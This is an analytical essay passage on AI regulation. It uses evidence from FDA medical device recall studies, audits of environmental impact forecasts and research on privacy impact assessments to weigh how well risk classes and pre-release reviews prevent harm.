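A device's class greatly affects manufacturers' costs. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms that put the average cost at $24 million for 510(k) clearance and $75 million for premarket approval.

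### Recalls by review route

From 2005 to 2009, the FDA listed 113 medical device recalls for hazards that could cause death or serious health problems. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, traced how each device had reached the market. Eighty (71%) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had premarket approval and eight (7%) had needed no review. The researchers concluded that the system needed reform.

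These figures seem to show that the lighter review lets dangerous devices through, but far more devices take that route. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed every device that entered the US market by either route from 2008 to 2017, for between two and twelve years:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
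| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a recall in the most serious category | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

Of the medical devices with a serious recall, 93% had 510(k) clearance. But after allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval, the stricter review, were about seven times as likely to have a serious recall as those with 510(k) clearance. Neither figure shows whether strict review works, because devices that are more dangerous to begin with, such as pacemakers, get stricter review. Comparisons between AI risk classes have the same problem.

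The table is also a rough test of the classification. If a serious recall counts as harm, the strict route covered 16 of the 232 harmful devices, a sensitivity of 7%. It also covered 294 of the 28,324 others, a false-positive rate of 1%. The sensitivity is probably an underestimate, since strict review may have prevented some failures that would have led to serious recalls. Still, a class that contains 1% of products will miss most of the harm unless nearly all the danger is concentrated there. An AI regulator could also find that most serious incidents involve systems in the lower classes, even if the high class is well chosen. That would be a reason to keep some basic duties for the lower classes, such as reporting incidents.

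A high risk class also did not guarantee a strict review. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review by Kramer and colleagues, notes that 13 of the 80 recalled devices with 510(k) clearance belonged to Class III. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA considered 342 submissions for Class III devices under the lighter 510(k) procedure and cleared 228. Premarket approval might have revealed the faults in those 13 devices sooner, but the trials behind such approvals are often small and could also have failed to reveal them.

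### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA has put nearly all AI-enabled devices in Class II. It had authorised more than 878 in that class by March 2024, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. A hospital therefore can't use the class to tell which AI-enabled devices are most likely to fail.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%), and 109 of the recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

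About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. One product with many recalls can distort such a figure, but counting each device once gives a similar result. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk fell in the first year. This suggests watching AI products in general closely during their first months of use, when a classification made before launch is first tested in real conditions.

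Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 4.7. Lee and colleagues had adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall, typically about 15 months after authorisation:

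| Clinical performance study | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

This threefold difference shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% risk of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

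The adjusted figures may understate the value of clinical studies. The statistical model is designed to pull weak effects towards zero, because there were few recalls and many possible explanations. It also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after launch. If a manufacturer skips a trial and misses a fault that users later report, leading to a recall, adjusting for those reports removes part of the effect of skipping the trial. However, the raw threefold difference probably overstates the effect, since devices with and without studies differ in other ways.

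Both studies took their devices from the FDA's list, so they don't independently confirm each other. A clinical study could also count as "reported" without details of its design. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the source of Ren and colleagues' recall data, found such details for only four of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study.

Devices with reported problems of use were also recalled more often, 12 of 31 (39%) compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). Such problems can arise when a hospital uses a device in conditions unlike those its developer had in mind. They illustrate the objection that an AI system's effects depend on its use, and they occur even though the FDA ties each device to an intended use.

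### Why recalls are not a count of harm

A recall removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules. Manufacturers usually start recalls voluntarily, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*. A recall happens only if somebody notices a problem, reports it and decides that it warrants action, so more recalls can mean more faults or better detection.

Dubin and colleagues point out that people are more likely to find problems in devices they use often, and that high-risk devices more commonly undergo studies after approval. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI-enabled devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Detection may also help explain the difference, because these companies' products may have many more users to discover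 faults.

Some serious harms never lead to a recall. Surgical morcellators, which cut up tissue inside the body, could spread cancerous cells, but the FDA issued warnings and guidance without a formal recall. A recall's official severity can also be a poor guide to the harm done. Dubin and colleagues judge that one metal hip implant did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler, although the stapler's recall was in the most serious category and the implant's was in the middle one.

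Software makes this harder because manufacturers can correct faults through updates that aren't labelled as recalls. Lee and colleagues could not count such updates. Among the devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 2.1% of standalone software products had a recall, compared with 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware. Standalone software may be safer, or its makers may find it easier to fix without a recall. An AI regulator that wants useful incident figures should therefore ask providers to report safety fixes as well as withdrawals.

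Following patients would provide better evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in August 2026, gives its result in its title and adds that the 510(k) process can pass evidence gaps from one product to the next, since a new device may qualify by resembling an older one that nobody had properly tested either.

### What happened when the FDA lowered a class

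Direct tests of the device classes are rare. Kramer and colleagues found only 20 studies of device approval from before July 2011, according to *Medical Device Regulation*, a commentary on their review. Rogers has since used difference-in-differences to compare device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that stayed in the same class. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the class than comparing very different devices, such as pacemakers and wheelchairs.

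Moving 12 device types from Class III to Class II at least doubled patent filings and new device submissions. It had no consistent effect on serious adverse events, though Rogers's preferred comparison suggested a rise in hospitalisations. Moving types from Class II to Class I reduced reported hospitalisations by 61% to 71% relative to the comparison groups, and lowered prices for procedures that used the devices by about a third.

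Rogers attributes the improvement in safety to legal liability. Manufacturers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with the FDA's rules. Once the FDA lifted those rules, the manufacturers lost this defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved more at large firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit than small firms that can go bankrupt. In 2015, the FDA also lowered the class of another group of devices whose manufacturers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not detectably change.

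Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, raises a serious problem with the injury data. The FDA's database began including hospital reports in 1991, distributor and voluntary reports in 1993, and manufacturer reports only in 1996. Many of the moves to Class I happened in the same decade, so differences between device types under the old reporting rules may be a poor guide to what would have happened under the new ones. Rogers's current version also divides injuries by the number of procedures for 15 device types, using data from 1996 onwards, and still finds a decline. This analysis avoids much of the reporting problem but covers only about a quarter of the device types that moved to Class I.

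Fiedler also doubts that the results apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose unusually low-risk ones to move to a lower class. So the study is better evidence that the FDA had kept some devices in too high a class than that the classes are unnecessary.

Moving a device type to a lower class also seems to be safer when the type is older. Rogers estimates that a move out of Class III no longer makes safety worse once the type has existed for about 30 years, and a move out of Class II once it has existed for about 63. These ages are rough because they come from lines fitted to a limited number of device types. The more useful point is that strict review helps most while people are still discovering how a product fails. Amazon began its résumé tool in 2014, so software of that kind is still young by this standard. If it is widely used, people could learn about its faults faster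 than they would over decades with an implant, but a provider that replaces the underlying model may have to start learning again.

### Where AI resembles a medical device

The closest match is an AI product with one fixed purpose, such as software that reads mammograms. In the EU, such a product can count as high-risk because it falls under product safety law. A hiring tool is a looser match, since an employer can start using it for promotions. A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose to test it against.

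Medical devices also change after approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* covers 373 devices with premarket approval and 10,766 later modifications, about 29 per device. Devices with more modifications had a higher risk of recall. The changes may have introduced faults, or complicated devices may need more changes and also fail more often. The FDA reviews these modifications through a formal approval process, whereas many AI providers can update a product every week without outside approval.

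The FDA's most important advantage may be its power to order a recall when a manufacturer refuses to act. An AI system can be much easier to withdraw than an implant. A provider that runs a hiring tool on its own servers can switch it off for every customer at once. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so review before release has to prevent more of the harm from models published for anyone to download.

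### Environmental forecasts and what happened

Environmental assessment also starts with a classification. In Australia, anyone planning a project that may significantly affect nationally important parts of the environment must refer it to the responsible minister, who decides whether it needs approval. When the national audit office (ANAO) examined the system, the government had received 6,253 referrals and decided that 1,846 (30%) needed approval. The developers of those projects must then predict their effects, and these predictions can later be compared with measurements.

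Few people make that comparison. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from a professional institute in Australia and New Zealand, mentions only a handful of studies that tried to verify the predictions. One of the larger ones, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), examined 865 predictions for 28 British projects through site visits, interviews and documents:

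| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% |

The auditors rated 79% of the predictions they could check as accurate or nearly so. They could not check the rest, mainly because of missing data, vague wording and effects that depended on time, so the share for all predictions could be anywhere from 44% to 88%. The auditors found only six effects that nobody had predicted. This is encouraging for early assessment, but they could find only effects that had left a trace in a document, on the site or in somebody's memory.

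Australia's first national audit applied a stricter test. It used only predictions precise enough to compare with a measurement and graded how close each one came. Average accuracy was 44%, which is the average grade, not the share of predictions that were right. Predictions that underestimated the damage were less accurate, averaging 33%, compared with 53% where the damage was as predicted or milder. These averages imply that developers underestimated the damage in a little under half of the predictions.

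Wind farms provide a test of whether assessors can at least rank projects by risk, which is closer to what a risk class does. In *Weak Relationship Between Risk Assessment Studies and Recorded Mortality in Wind Farms*, Ferrer, De Lucas and colleagues (2012) compared data from 53 assessments with bird deaths at 20 completed wind farms and found no relationship between predicted risk and recorded deaths. If the authorities had turned down the most dangerous proposals, the completed farms would have differed less in risk, making a relationship harder to detect. But the researchers also found that assessors had wrongly assumed that twice as many birds would mean twice as many deaths, and had judged each wind farm as a whole even though deaths depend heavily on the surroundings of individual turbines.

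The finding doesn't rule out better forecasts. *Landscapes for Energy and Wildlife*, a 2015 study of golden eagles, cites research on griffon vultures in which maps of nests and roosts across a large area predicted deaths far better than bird counts at the site. An AI assessor could also measure the wrong thing by counting how many people a hiring tool ranks without looking at how recruiters use the rankings in each department.

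Predicted benefits get even less scrutiny. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited the promised economic benefits of three coal mines in endangered caribou habitat in British Columbia. They note that officials often approve projects because the expected benefits seem to outweigh the environmental damage, but rarely check whether those benefits occur.

These audits measure the accuracy of forecasts, so they can't show whether assessment made a project less harmful. A mine or wind farm stays in one place and keeps a fairly stable purpose while scientists measure its effects, whereas a provider may have replaced the version of an AI system that assessors examined. But software is much easier to change than a mine is to move, so an inaccurate forecast for AI need not do lasting damage if somebody notices it in time.

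Whether anyone notices an assessment's mistakes depends on monitoring. *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process* (Ahammed, 2007) describes monitoring and auditing as two of the weakest parts of environmental assessment worldwide. A legal duty to monitor can help. According to *Towards increasing the utility of follow up in Canadian EA*, Canada's 1992 law required follow-up programmes to consider both the accuracy of predictions and the success of mitigation. An equivalent assessment of a hiring tool would name the figure the employer will track, who will collect it and when.

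### Privacy assessments and the missing outcome data

Privacy impact assessment examines how a project will use personal data. Of the three fields, it is the closest to AI assessment and has the weakest evidence on outcomes. EU data protection law requires a version of it for projects likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, so a classification triggers the assessment here too.

Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, searched four research databases for studies of how these assessments work in practice, and narrowed 746 records to 45 studies. Twenty-eight used qualitative methods such as case studies and interviews, and only four used surveys. More than a third of the 45 were partly or wholly first-hand accounts, some of them about companies such as Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone. Many of the qualitative studies did not properly explain how the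 researchers collected or analysed their data.

Such research can show how people carry out an assessment and what they think it achieved, but not how many breaches the assessment prevented. Some of the studies criticise the lack of evidence that privacy assessments achieve their goals at a reasonable cost. *Privacy impact assessment reports* examines finished reports from five countries and calls for more research on what assessors actually do.

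Practitioners reported that assessments made developers justify collecting data, and that an early warning could lead a team to choose a less intrusive design. One Dutch study found that reports were better when managers and other key people had to sign them. These are reasons to expect less harm, but nobody measured whether harm fell.

These assessments also failed in ways familiar from AI. Some organisations assessed a project after fixing its design, or filed the report and forgot it. Others considered the risk to themselves but not to the people whose data they held. Assessors, whether employees or consultants, depended on income from the organisation they were assessing. Some clients pressed them to tone down the final report to make it less useful to critics.

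Even with better data, counting breaches would be a poor test of privacy assessments. Suppose a hospital deletes records it no longer needs because of an assessment. Thieves may be just as likely to break in, but they will get data on fewer patients. Researchers would learn more by counting the people affected and recording how sensitive their data was.

These weaknesses could carry over into AI assessment. The EU now allows organisations to reuse parts of a data protection assessment in a fundamental rights assessment, so an omission in the first can reappear in the second.

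EU privacy law has one feature worth copying. An organisation must consult the data protection authority before starting a project if its assessment finds a high risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. This brings in an independent reviewer while the project can still change, provided the organisation admits the risk and the authority has enough staff to respond. Authorities could compare each project's plans before and after consultation and publish how many projects changed, which would provide some of the missing evidence.
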